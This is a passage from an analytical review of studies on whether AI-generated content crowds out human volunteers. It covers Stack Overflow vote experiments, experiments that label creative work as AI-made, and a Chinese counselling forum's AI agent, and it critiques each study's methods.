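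The type of content matters too. Once every road on a map is correctly placed and named, contributors have little to do except keep it current, whereas an encyclopaedia article can always grow. In August 2016, for example, a single editor expanded the French page on Córdoba, one of the pages that had received extra text, from 19,426 to 100,702 characters. Text also has less obvious owners. Hinnosaar and colleagues point out that a mapper can feel responsible for a particular bridge, while many people rewrite the same paragraph.

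Mappers also gain more from their own corrections, since they may use the map to find their way. This could give them a reason to fix an error on their own street, but they could lose that reason once an import has supplied a usable map.

The effect of a community's stage is less clear. OpenStreetMap was young in the United States when the census data arrived, while Wikipedia was well established by 2014. Nagaraj found that committed contributors kept contributing, which suggests that a full map mainly discourages newcomers, and a young community has many of them. But on Wikipedia, younger pages gained more editing than older ones in the first year after content was added.

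Other imports into OpenStreetMap also raise doubts. Witt, Loos and Zipf studied large imports in the Netherlands and India, and HeiGIT's *Analysing the Impact of Large Data Imports in OpenStreetMap* (2021) summarises their results. More people were active during or after most of the imports than before them. The increase was largest for the 2007 and 2008 imports, when the project was young, and activity fell back slightly after some later ones. Most of the people involved had made their first contribution during the import, but these newcomers were less likely to continue afterwards than people who had been active before.

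This study is a weaker test than Nagaraj's because it follows activity mainly during the imports, and its counts include accounts that people opened just to load the data. One of the Indian imports involved only 18 contributors. The two studies do not strictly conflict, since an import can attract contributors at first and still leave them with less to do a few years later.

In all these cases the new content was added once and then didn't change, whereas an AI agent on a forum keeps replying for as long as volunteers do. The imports also diverted little praise from people, since an imported road on a map doesn't take likes away from the roads that volunteers add. They are mainly evidence on whether people stop contributing when someone else has already met the need, and provide little evidence on attention dilution.

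### When the readers disappear

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked access to Wikipedia from the mainland. Contributors elsewhere could still edit the Chinese-language edition, but they lost many of their readers and fellow editors. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) found that these unblocked contributors reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average.

Much of the theory of public goods predicts the opposite. The pure altruist in the earlier forum example, for instance, does more when others do less. Zhang and Zhu explain their result by social benefits, which they argue grow with both a person's contributions and the size of the group, so a smaller group makes each contribution less rewarding. Consistent with this, contributors who appeared to place more value on social benefits reduced their contributions more.

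The finding is strong evidence that people write partly for others. The unblocked editors had lost no income, the software had not changed, and they could hardly have caused the block themselves. It is less clear what they valued in an audience, because the block removed several things at once. There were fewer readers to notice an article but also fewer who needed it, so an editor who cared only about being useful might have cut back too. Editors also had fewer colleagues to argue with and fewer new articles by others to correct or extend. Some of the 42.8% drop may come from this loss of material to work on rather than from lost recognition.

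The block of Chinese Wikipedia resembles diversion more than attention dilution, because it removed part of the audience. With diversion, people take their questions to a private chatbot, and a forum loses readers, askers and future volunteers, much as Chinese Wikipedia did. With dilution, machine-made images fill an art site, and the visitors are still there but look at something else. An artist who cares about likes per drawing may react the same way to both, but one who mainly wants company will mind dilution much less, as long as the other artists stay.

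### One vote from a stranger

If recognition keeps people contributing, extra recognition should make them contribute more. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022. Four times a day, a script picked new questions at random, gave some of them one anonymous upvote and others two, and left the rest as controls. The people who had asked the questions could not tell these votes from ordinary ones. The final sample has 22,856 people, each with one question, of whom 16,137 received no experimental vote. The main measurements, taken four weeks after each question, ended two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Later follow-ups ran past the release for some participants.

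| Share of people who, within four weeks | No experimental vote | One or two votes | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |

The vote led about one in fifty people to answer a question when they otherwise would not have. The effect is small, but it came from a single click by a stranger. After twelve weeks, the effect on asking had nearly disappeared, while the vote still raised the share of people answering by 6.4%. A second vote had no measurable additional effect, although the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference between one vote and two.

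However, an upvote on Stack Overflow brings more than praise. It adds ten reputation points, which was a two-thirds increase for the median participant, who had 15. It also moves the question up in the site's ranking, so more people see it and someone is more likely to answer. Among questions that had no answer at the start, an upvote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points.

To estimate how much of the effect came from these additional answers, Wachs and colleagues looked at people in the control group. After adjustment for other differences, those who received an answer were 18.7 points more likely to answer someone else later than those who did not. If receiving the answer caused this entire gap, the additional answers account for 0.079 × 18.7, or about 1.5 points, of a total effect of 2.3 points in this group, which is roughly 65%, with a wide margin of error. The same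 calculation for asking gives 20%. Both figures are probably too high, because people who write good questions are more likely both to get answers and to stay.

Much of the apparent effect of praise may therefore be an effect of being helped. People whose questions received many views but no answer were no more likely to take part later. Wachs and colleagues suggest that someone who has been helped wants to help others in turn, comes to feel like a member, or gets into the habit of visiting. If only answers from people have this effect, an AI agent that replies first on a forum could reduce the number of future volunteers without discouraging any current ones. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because all the answers in this analysis came before ChatGPT.

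Missing data weakens these results. The researchers planned to include 33,600 people, but about a third dropped out of the data, mostly because their question disappeared from the site. The control group lost more people than the group with two votes. To see how much this could matter, the researchers removed the surplus people from the groups that had received votes, assuming first that they were the most active and then that they were the least active. The effect on answering then lies between −1.2 and +2.9 points for everyone who received a vote, and between +0.9 and +2.8 for people who received exactly one. The evidence that a single vote increases answering is therefore solid, but the pooled figures in the table are less certain.

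The vote had no detectable effect among the 4,292 people whose question already had an answer at the start. The test could only exclude effects of more than five points, so it could have missed an effect as large as the overall one, which was about two points. Praise may also matter little once people have an answer.

Most of these people had come to ask for help, and nearly a third were posting for the first time. Volunteers who regularly answer questions may respond differently. Wachs and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Jiang (2025), who gave anonymous upvotes to the answers of people already active on Stack Overflow. The recipients then posted 15% more answers but did not ask more questions. Awards that other people can see have larger effects. On Wikipedia, symbolic awards kept about 20% more editors active in a 2017 study by Gallus, and in an experiment that Restivo and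 van de Rijt published in 2012, a token of thanks from another editor raised productivity by 60% over 90 days.

### Which links depend on the setting

There is good evidence that recognition increases effort. In experiments on two sites, both newcomers and regulars contributed more after receiving several forms of praise. The size of the effect varies a great deal, and a public award appears to have a larger effect than an anonymous vote.

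All of these experiments increased the recognition people received, whereas machine output would reduce it. The effect of losing recognition may not be simply the reverse of the effect of gaining it. If the first vote a person receives matters and the second hardly does, losing votes would mainly discourage people who go from one vote to none.

The evidence that an audience matters comes from a single dramatic event. The direction of the effect is convincing, but the 42.8% figure is not a forecast for a forum that loses readers to chatbots, because Chinese Wikipedia lost readers and writers at the same time and its remaining contributors knew why.

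Whether existing content discourages people from contributing depends most on the setting. It seems to do so when it covers nearly everything a newcomer could add and the work has a natural end. Forum questions fit this description because a correct answer finishes each one, and an AI agent can answer every question on the site. An art site, however, can always use more drawings. If AI images discourage artists, the cause is more likely to be lost attention or income than a lack of work left to do.

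## Experiments that change only what people believe about authorship

When AI-generated content fills a site, readers have more to look at, clients have a cheaper alternative and some questions no longer need an answer. Experimenters can remove these influences by showing everyone the same text or picture and randomly telling half the participants that a person made it and half that an AI did. Any difference in what the two groups do next should then come from their belief about the author. Participants have no clients to lose or audience to share, so most of the effects that could be mistaken for crowding-out can't occur.

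The two main experiments of this kind had opposite results. In one, people contributed less after judging work they believed an AI had made. In the other, this belief made more people want to try the work themselves.

### Slogans for drinking water

In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) ran an experiment in early 2025 on 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people from survey panels built to represent each country's population. Participants read that many people drink too little water and that their answers would help show which slogans encourage people to drink more. They first rated how meaningful they found the task of judging slogans, on a scale from 1 to 7. Then they scored three slogans, such as "Don't wait, hydrate!", for creativity and persuasiveness. Half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI-powered marketing software had.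 Afterwards, participants rated the task's meaningfulness again and said how much they trusted that kind of author to write a good slogan. Finally, the researchers asked whether they had a slogan idea of their own.

The answer to this last question is the experiment's only measure of effort. The three researchers read the replies separately and counted a person as contributing if at least two of them saw a genuine slogan. They mention no reward for adding one, so the people who did were apparently doing a little extra unpaid work. The paper does not measure how long anyone spent on a slogan or how good it was.

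Nikolova and colleagues thought the label could raise or lower motivation. Participants might feel more needed as the human check on a machine, or want to show that a person could do better. But they might decide that the creative part was already done.

| Effect of the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task meaning (7-point scale) | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
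| Share adding a slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 | −4.4 | −3.4 |
| Trust in the author to write a creative slogan (5-point scale) | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Creativity rating of the slogans (5-point scale) | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

The drop in meaning is very small, about 0.07 standard deviations, and is statistically significant only in the pooled data. The 3.4-point drop in effort is more substantial. About 26% of all participants added a slogan, so the drop amounts to roughly 13% fewer contributors. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is about 0.7 to 6.1 points.

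The Dutch participants account for most of that drop. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, describes the effects in the two countries as similar. That overstates the similarity for effort, although the gap between the countries could be due to chance. The American figure in the table is weighted to match the population, but the pooled figure is not. The pooled figure implies an unweighted American drop of about 2 points.

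There are other reasons to be cautious about the 3.4-point figure. In their plan for the experiment in *Machines and Meaning*, Milanova, Nikolova and Wang (2025) named task meaning as the main outcome and slogan-writing as a secondary one. The Dutch AI group also had, by chance, fewer people with a degree (43% against 48%), and people with a degree were more likely to write slogans. But adjusting for this and other background differences only moves the Dutch estimate from 4.6 to 4.4 points.

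The reason people wrote fewer slogans is less certain. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that the AI label made participants' own part seem less significant, which would explain both results. But meaning fell slightly more in the United States, where effort hardly changed, than in the Netherlands, where effort fell most. These differences are within the margin of error, so they neither support nor refute the explanation. The researchers say their design can't distinguish a weaker sense of ownership from other causes, such as worry about AI replacing people's jobs.

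### Measuring oneself against a machine

*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports a different set of experiments, on confidence. Reich and Teeny start from social comparison theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954. People often have no objective way to tell how good they are at something, so they compare themselves with others. Seeing someone worse usually raises their opinion of themselves, and seeing someone better lowers it, provided the other seems moderately similar to them. Reich and Teeny argue that people now treat AI as similar enough for such comparisons and consider it worse than a person at creative work.

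The seven main experiments and four supplementary ones had 6,801 participants in total, who were American and British users of Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They earned 20 cents a minute for studies that mostly took one to three minutes. In each main experiment, participants saw a piece of work by either an AI or, supposedly, another Prolific user, then rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could have produced something better.

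| What participants saw | Participants | Confidence, AI label | Confidence, human label | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about an antidepressant | 400 | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Pencil drawing of a hand with an eye in the palm | 399 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem by Robert Frost, without his name | 400 | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Short story about rain | 400 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 401 | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
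| Good or bad cartoon caption | 802 | 3.61 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Story about rain (half of a larger experiment) | about 400 | 5.36 | 4.37 | 0.62 |
| Factual text about rain (the other half) | about 400 | 3.05 | 3.03 | none |

The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. So the label had a small to medium effect on every kind of creative work, much larger than its effect on task meaning in the slogan experiment.

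In all the creative experiments, participants also rated the author as less able when they thought it was an AI. Those who rated the author lower tended to be more confident in themselves. This fits the social comparison account, but it is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't control what each person thought of the author. The factual text provides better evidence, because participants thought AI and people were about equally good at writing such a text, and the label made no difference to their confidence.

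One weakness of the confidence question is that participants who think poorly of an AI's joke can say they could write a better one without thinking any more highly of themselves. The experiment with 401 people partly addresses this, because everyone then wrote a caption for the same cartoon and rated how funny their own caption was. Those who had seen the AI-labelled caption gave theirs an average of 3.52, against 3.16 in the other group. The effect size was 0.22, about half that for the original question. Three judges who did not know which label each writer had seen found the two groups' captions about equally funny (1.92 and 1.98), so the label changed people's opinion of their work but not its quality.

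Only the first experiment with the rain story gives evidence on effort. Participants believed that they could write their own story afterwards, using the same template of sentence openings such as "Once upon a time". Of those who thought an AI had written the rain story, 23.5% said they were willing to write one, compared with 14.5% of the others. With about 200 people in each group, the true difference could be roughly 1 to 17 points. Nobody who agreed had to write a story, so these percentages may overstate how many people would have done so.

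Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, give a reason to be careful with what people say about AI writing. They showed 654 Americans the first part of a story by GPT-4 and let half of them believe that an acclaimed author had written it. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying text, to read the ending. They could be held to their offers, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The AI label lowered their rating of the story by 0.28 standard deviations but had almost no effect on what they offered, even among the 36.6% who said they would pay more for a human author.

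Participants who had offered enough work then copied text for one minute, and those in the AI group typed 19.4% more words. Nikolova and colleagues point out that this result covers only people who had chosen to work for the ending. The task was also routine typing in exchange for the ending, so the result is a poor guide to whether people will volunteer ideas.

### How the label can both discourage and encourage

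The slogan and story results are compatible if people deciding whether to contribute consider both how likely they are to produce something good and how much it would matter if they did. The AI label may make them think they are more likely to produce something good, but that doing so would matter less.

Suppose a woman thinks she has a 50% chance of writing a good slogan, and a good slogan would be worth 10 to her. Trying is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. She needs at least 4.5 to justify the effort, so she tries. Then she learns that the existing slogans came from an AI. She feels more capable and puts her chances at 60%, but a good slogan now seems worth only 7. Trying is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, so she doesn't try. If the value had fallen only to 9, trying would be worth 5.4, and she would be more motivated than before.

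This would explain why the results differ. The slogans were for a health campaign, so people who wanted to contribute had a reason to consider whether their help was needed. The stories about rain had no practical use, so people would write them mainly for fun, and the label could hardly make them less useful.

The slogan experiment also shows that confidence can't be the whole explanation. Participants there trusted the AI less than the professional, so they too saw it as the weaker author, and a professional is presumably more intimidating than another Prolific user. If people had only been comparing abilities, the AI label should have brought in more slogans, but it brought in fewer.

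Still, nobody has measured confidence and meaning in the same experiment, and the two tasks differ in other ways, since the template made it easy to start a story, while a slogan needs an idea. To test this directly, researchers could ask people to write the same thing under both labels and tell only some of them that somebody will use it.

The difference matters for practical advice. In *Artificial confidence?* (Dolan, 2025), Reich says that companies and educators could show people AI-labelled work to make them more confident. This may help a student who is afraid to start a required essay. It could backfire on a forum where volunteers answer in order to be useful, because their situation is much like that of the people who were asked for a slogan.

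### If people come to think the AI is better

Reich and Teeny's account implies that the encouraging effect depends on a low opinion of AI. If people came to see AI as better than a human peer, the AI label should make them less confident. None of the experiments included an AI that participants considered superior, so this prediction is untested.

Participants came closest to seeing the AI and the person as equally able when the text was a factual one about rain. They rated the AI's ability at 5.04 and the person's at 5.19, a difference that could easily be chance, and their own confidence was the same under both labels. Seeing the two as equals therefore removed the boost in confidence but did not reverse it. Reich and Teeny did not ask these participants whether they wanted to write a factual text, so the effect on effort is unknown.

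Two supplementary experiments, with 800 people each, tested whether opinions of AI can change. The researchers described the author, whether AI or human, as having more or less emotional depth in one experiment and as more or less authentic in the other. Participants were less confident when the description was more flattering, and this was equally true for AI and human authors. The AI label still raised confidence on average.

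The quality of the work affects people's confidence more than the label does. In the experiment with good and bad captions, a good caption lowered confidence by 1.40 points, while the AI label raised it by 0.42. The effects were additive, so someone who sees a good caption labeled as AI should be about a point less confident than someone who sees a bad one labeled as human. As AI work improves, people may lose confidence even if they still look down on AI as an author.

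People's low opinion of AI as an author may not last. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Evidence on current attitudes is mixed. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which readers rated creative writing lower once they learned that AI had helped produce it, and attempts to reduce this bias had little success. But Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no such penalty on average when 254 people read stories of about 200 words, although they assumed that the human-labelled stories had taken far longer to write. A sample of this size could miss a small penalty. Ratings of a story are also an imperfect guide to people's confidence, which in Reich and Teeny's data depended more reliably on their opinion of the author's general ability than of the particular piece.

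If people come to rate AI above themselves, they will be discouraged from contributing because they will expect to add less and what they add will seem less necessary. The slogan experiment suggests that effort can fall even while people still think the AI is the weaker author, so it may well fall further if they come to think the AI is better. People who write or draw purely for enjoyment have less reason to stop, since they don't need to be better than anyone.

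Even in 2024 and early 2025, the authorship label did not raise people's confidence when they read the factual text about rain. A programming answer is more like that text than like a poem, so volunteers who answer factual questions may already have lost any encouragement they once got from comparing themselves with AI.

These experiments measure one reaction, minutes after a person reads a label. They can't show whether that reaction fades or grows as AI-made work becomes an everyday sight. On a real art site, AI images also compete with artists for attention, and that competition could easily outweigh any gain in confidence.

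### Using AI oneself

Working with an AI is a different experience from seeing work that it has made. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total. People did better on a task when they worked with an AI, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task, which they did alone. After this switch, they felt more in control, but also more bored and less intrinsically motivated.

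Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 American adults who regularly used AI to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. The participants rated their intrinsic motivation at 4.93 out of 7 for the work made alone and 4.08 for the work made with AI. In a preregistered replication with 250 British adults, the figures were 4.81 and 4.21. The scale includes wishes such as learning new things and expressing one's true self, so it measures more than enjoyment of the activity.

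The comparison of recalled works can't establish that using AI reduces motivation, although the paper's subtitle states that it "reduces" authenticity and other benefits. Participants chose when to use AI, and they may have used it for the projects they cared about least. Pay is unlikely to explain the difference, at least in the American sample, where 149 of the works made alone and 142 of those made with AI were unpaid.

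## An AI agent in a Chinese counselling forum

The counsellors Zhang and colleagues studied could lose clients, unlike the participants in the label experiments. In February 2023 a Chinese counselling platform introduced an AI agent in part of its public forum, and the researchers followed 1,663 counsellors for the next 36 weeks. They report that counsellors as a whole replied to more patients, but each reply received fewer likes.

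They explain this with three channels: intrinsic crowding-out, competitive effort and demand expansion. The study is the most direct field test of the crowding-out argument, but its data support some of the channels much better than others.

### The platform and the agent

The platform has about 42,000 licensed counsellors and more than 43 million registered patients. Counsellors answer patients' posts for free in the public forum and sell private one-to-one sessions, which are the platform's main source of revenue. A patient who likes a free answer may later book a session with the counsellor who wrote it, so counsellors can answer posts to attract clients as well as to help people. Zhang and colleagues do not name the platform, but it is probably Yidianling (壹点灵), whose app page gives the same numbers of counsellors and patients.

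The forum has two main parts. Posts in "Answers" must be longer than twenty words and tend to ask a definite question, while "Thoughts" is more casual. On 17 February the agent began replying to patients in Thoughts only. It offers sympathy and practical suggestions, and continues the conversation if the patient writes back. Its replies are 100 to 200 words long, about the same as a counsellor's. By the eleventh week it was responding in under 200 minutes.

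According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent wrote nearly 100 times as many replies a week as an average counsellor. This must refer to counsellors who posted that week, because the mean across the whole sample is only 0.077 replies a week in Thoughts, and 100 times that is fewer than eight. Counsellors who replied at all in a given week wrote about 5.5 replies, which would put the agent at about 550, enough to answer nearly all of the 560 posts patients wrote in Thoughts in an average week.

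### Three comparisons

The researchers used the two comparisons already mentioned and added an interrupted time series:

- **Another platform.** They paired 492 of the counsellors with 492 similar ones on a Chinese platform that had no AI agent, matching them on characteristics such as specialty, ratings and number of patients.
- **The year before.** They compared all 1,663 counsellors with themselves in the same weeks of 2022.
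- **The trend before launch.** They fitted one trend to the ten weeks before the launch and another to the weeks after it, and measured the jump between the two.

| Change after the launch (log scale) | Another platform | The year before | The trend before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies per counsellor per week | +0.006 | +0.025 | +0.009 |
| Average length of replies | +0.052 | +0.113 | +0.049 |
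| Likes per reply | −0.125 | −0.102 | −0.148 |

Each change has the same direction in all three designs. The increase in replies is clearly distinguishable from chance in the last two designs but only marginally in the first. None of the changes in length is distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error are wide enough that replies could have become a quarter longer undetected.

### How many more replies?

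The figures for replies are hard to interpret because counsellors posted nothing in Thoughts in 98.6% of the weeks in the data. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually use $\log(1+y)$ instead. Zhang and colleagues give this formula for patients' posts and presumably used it for replies too.

*Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that 0.025 cannot be read as 2.5% more replies when a change moves people away from zero. The percentage increase is undefined for a counsellor who goes from no replies a week to one. On the log scale she moves by 0.69, about as much as a colleague who goes from 10 replies to 20 (0.65). If replies were counted per year instead, her move from 0 to 52 would count as 3.97, while her colleague's figure would rise only to about 0.69. Chen and Roth prove that changing the units in this way can produce an estimate of any size.

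It is safer to convert the estimates back into replies. If all the extra activity came from counsellors writing one reply in weeks when they would otherwise have written none, each counsellor wrote one extra reply every 116 weeks according to the comparison with another platform, every 77 weeks according to the trend, and every 28 weeks according to the comparison with 2022. If the extra replies came in typical bursts of 5 or 6, there would be roughly twice as many of them. The average is one reply every 13 weeks, so the increase could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%.

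Chen and Roth recommend methods that avoid this problem, such as Poisson regression, which can express the change as a percentage of the average. Researchers can also estimate separately whether people reply at all and how much they write when they do. Zhang and colleagues don't report results from either approach.

### More replies than when?

The largest estimate, 0.025, comes from the comparison with 2022. A further reason to doubt it is that counsellors were active in less than half as many weeks in 2023 as in 2022. The regressions for reply length include only weeks with a reply, so their observation counts show how many weeks counsellors were active. The regression for 2023 alone has 424 observations and the one for both years has 1,891, which leaves 1,467 for 2022. Another 282 active weeks appear in neither regression, probably because each was a counsellor's only active week that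 year. Even if all of these were in 2023, the total for that year would be only 706.

Counsellors were therefore much less active in Thoughts in the year the agent arrived. The positive estimate means only that the change after mid-February was more favourable in 2023 than in 2022. If activity fell steeply during 2022, counsellors who were already posting little by early 2023 could not reduce their replies by as much. The comparison could then show a gain even if the agent had no effect.

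The week-by-week estimates show no difference between the two years' trends in the ten weeks before the launch, which is reassuring. They then show a drop of 0.032 in the week of the launch, no clear change in the next six weeks, and an increase of 0.036 from the seventh week onwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that counsellors needed time to learn and adapt. The agent was also getting faster during these weeks, so a delay is plausible. But the estimates are differences between years, so the increase could come from more replies in April 2023 or fewer in April 2022. A delay is also hard to reconcile with the third design, which found an immediate jump at the launch.

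The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. Zhang and colleagues calculate them as though each counsellor provided separate evidence, but the agent arrived once, on one platform, and a holiday or an advertising campaign can affect everyone there in the same week. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates the danger. It repeated its analysis with false release dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect, and found "effects" as large as those in published studies, because the groups of communities it compared had already been following different trends.

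These problems make it uncertain whether the agent increased replies in Thoughts. There is less reason to suspect a large decrease, because the two designs that do not rely on 2022 also point to a small increase.

### Fewer likes

Likes were scarce even before the agent was introduced. The average reply in the data got 0.162 likes, or about one for every six replies. At such low levels, a fall of 0.10 to 0.15 on the log scale means roughly one fewer like for every six to nine replies, so counsellors lost much of the little recognition they had.

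Attention dilution predicts this, and all three designs show it. However, the evidence comes from few observations, only 424 in the trend design, and two of the three estimates are only marginally significant. Users of the comparison platform also behave very differently, since replies there seem to attract many more likes. Zhang and colleagues describe an immediate and lasting fall, but the weekly estimates are erratic: strongly negative one week after the launch, near zero in the second and fourth weeks, and strongly negative again in the sixth.

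The cause of the fall in likes is less certain than the fall itself. Patients may have given their likes to the agent instead, or counsellors may have been replying in more threads, each with fewer readers. Patients who had moved over from Answers may also have been less inclined to click like. Any of these would make replying less rewarding, but removing the agent would eliminate only some of them.

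### Patients moved to the part with the agent

Because patients wrote hundreds of posts a week in each part of the forum, the log figures for these totals can be converted into percentages. Compared with the same weeks of 2022, posts in Thoughts rose by 0.734, or roughly doubled. After Zhang and colleagues controlled for the number of counsellors' replies, which might attract patients, the increase was still 0.452, or 57%. Meanwhile, posts in Answers fell by 1.029, or 64%.

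Zhang and colleagues describe this as an expansion of demand, with some activity moving over from Answers. Their own numbers suggest that nearly all of it moved:

| Patients' posts per week (approximate) | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | 387 | 807 |
| Answers | 687 | 246 |
| Both | 1,074 | 1,053 |

The first column shows the regression constants converted into posts, and the second shows those values after applying the estimated changes. Both columns give typical values rather than exact averages, so the small fall in the total is weak evidence of a real decline. But there is no sign that the agent greatly increased the total number of posts on the platform.

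Evidence from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, also suggests that AI replies can redirect activity without increasing it. *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* studied a Weibo-run bot that comments on users' posts. Posts the bot commented on attracted more engagement, but the users who wrote them mainly went on to write more posts related to the bot rather than more posts overall. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement*, the data covered more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024, and people often responded to one another rather than to the bot. Weibo users are not usually waiting for help, though, so a quick reply may matter less to them than to a patient.

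Counsellors in Thoughts have more people to help whether or not the additional patients are new to the platform. When Zhang and colleagues control for the number of patients' posts, the estimated increase in counsellors' replies shrinks from 0.025 to 0.002. Counsellors thus seem to have replied more because more patients were posting in Thoughts, which would make this the best-supported of the three channels within that part of the forum. But the same doubts about 2022 apply, because anything that changed both patients' and counsellors' activity that year would produce the same pattern.

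Counsellors' replies fell by 0.011 on the log scale in Answers and rose by 0.025 in Thoughts. This doesn't establish that the rise outweighed the fall, because counsellors wrote about four times as many replies in Answers, and log figures from two such different distributions cannot be added. The paper gives no estimate for both parts combined, so the total number of free replies counsellors wrote may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

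Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline in Answers to counsellors shifting their limited time to Thoughts as patients moved there. But in their data, in weeks when a counsellor replied more in Thoughts, she also tended to reply more in Answers. Perhaps counsellors have busy and quiet weeks that affect both, but there is no direct sign that individual counsellors shifted time from Answers to Thoughts. They may just have found fewer patients in Answers.

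### Counsellors with and without paying clients

To separate intrinsic crowding-out from competitive effort, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2022 for the two groups mentioned earlier: counsellors who had replied in the forum before the launch but sold no sessions, and those who had sold sessions but never replied.

| Change in replies in Thoughts (log scale) | Replied, sold no sessions | Sold sessions, never replied |
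|---|---|---|
| Compared with 2022 | −0.176 | +0.029 |
| After controlling for patients' posts | −0.142 | −0.003 |
| Counsellors (from observation counts) | 42 | 607 |

The paper's case for intrinsic crowding-out rests on the left column, which shows that counsellors who posted without earning anything cut back sharply, even though there were more patients to help. But this evidence comes from about 42 people, since the regression has 3,948 observations and each counsellor contributes 94 weeks. The way the researchers formed the groups is a more serious problem.

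People who are chosen because they were recently active tend to be less active later, even if nothing about them has changed. Suppose 100 counsellors are equally motivated, their motivation never changes, and each replies in one week out of twenty, at random. During any ten weeks, about 40 of them will reply at least once. Those 40 will have been active in 12.5% of the ten weeks, on average, because they were selected for having replied. Afterwards they return to their usual 5%, a 60% fall that could look like a loss of motivation. The other 60 counsellors go from 0% to 5%, which could look like a gain.

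Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching people on their earlier outcomes can cause it and so create bias. Sorting people by their earlier outcomes, as Zhang and colleagues did, carries the same risk. The group that had replied before was likely to reply less later, while the group that had never replied could not reply less.

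The comparison with 2022 does not solve the problem. The paper does not specify how long a period it used to classify counsellors. Whether that period was only the ten weeks before the launch or also included 2022, the months after the launch fall outside it, so the drift would appear then. Controlling for patients' posts doesn't help either, because the drift does not depend on how many patients are asking. The paper's only appendix checks how well the counsellors from the two platforms were matched and does not discuss this problem.

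The size of the fall is another warning sign. On the same log scale, the estimated fall is 0.176, but the first group's estimated average without the agent is only 0.163. Since nobody can write fewer than zero replies, even a complete stop from that average would be too small a fall. The group must have started from an unusually high level in early 2023, or its replies must have risen during the same months of 2022. Selecting people for being active in early 2023 would tend to produce such a high starting level.

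Some of the 42 may also have been hoping for a first client and given up when free answers did not bring one.

The right-hand column is no better as evidence of competitive effort, because the increase disappears after controlling for the number of patients' posts. Zhang and colleagues respond that these counsellors' effort grew in proportion to their opportunities, which need not mean their incentives stayed the same. That is true, but a counsellor who never thought about her rivals would also reply more when twice as many patients were posting. The contest model also gives little reason to expect a competitive response with so many competitors.

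The two groups also leave out most of the sample: 1,014 counsellors who had done either both kinds of work before the launch or neither. Since the overall estimate is an average over everyone, these counsellors' average change must have been about +0.031, and they account for roughly three quarters of the net increase. Any explanation of why counsellors as a whole replied more would therefore mainly have to explain why this group did.

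### New clients for counsellors who kept posting

If counsellors compete for clients by answering in public, those who stay silent should lose business. Zhang and colleagues tested this by counting the patients who booked a counsellor for the first time. For the roughly 222 counsellors who posted in the forum after the launch, new patients increased by 0.072 on the log scale. For the other 1,441 or so, who posted nothing, they fell by 0.025. If these changes came from weeks switching between none and one new patient, a counsellor who posted gained a patient about every ten weeks, and one who didn't lost a patient about every 28 weeks.

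Here the researchers grouped counsellors by what they did after the launch, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A counsellor who decides to put more time into the platform will probably answer more posts and accept more bookings, while one who is leaving for another job will stop doing both. The active group would then gain patients relative to the idle group even if no patient read a free answer.

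The numbers also fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that the platform could benefit from both the agent and continued human participation. Weighting the two changes by group size gives an average of about −0.012 on the log scale, a slight fall in new paying patients for the counsellors as a whole. The actual total could still have risen if a few busy counsellors gained enough patients, because the log scale gives less weight to large numbers.

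Other research partly supports the idea that free answers bring in clients. Beijing Institute of Technology's *A key international cooperation project research result is published* describes an earlier study by a team that included Yan, one of the three researchers. That study found that offering free services raised counsellors' paid sales by 5%. But more answers may not always help. In *Exploring Client Preferences for Psychological Counselors in a Chinese Online Health Community*, Feng, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected data on 487 Yidianling counsellors four times during 2023. Client numbers rose with the number of free answers up to a point and then fell. Their coefficients imply a peak at about 200 answers, below the sample average of 276.

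Feng and colleagues suggest that clients doubt the sincerity of a counsellor who gives away too much. If so, many established counsellors had little to gain from answering more posts to stay visible. The result is only tentative, because they measured clients by the total number of consultations and controlled for hours of service, which is almost the same thing (the correlation is 0.957).

### Which findings survive

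The movement of patients is the most convincing result. Posts roughly doubled in Thoughts, where the agent was, and fell by almost two thirds in the neighbouring section, which ordinary forum-wide drift would not easily explain. The loss of likes is reasonably credible because three different comparisons show it, but its size is uncertain. Counsellors did not abandon Thoughts when the agent began answering nearly everyone there, but the evidence that they replied more is weak.

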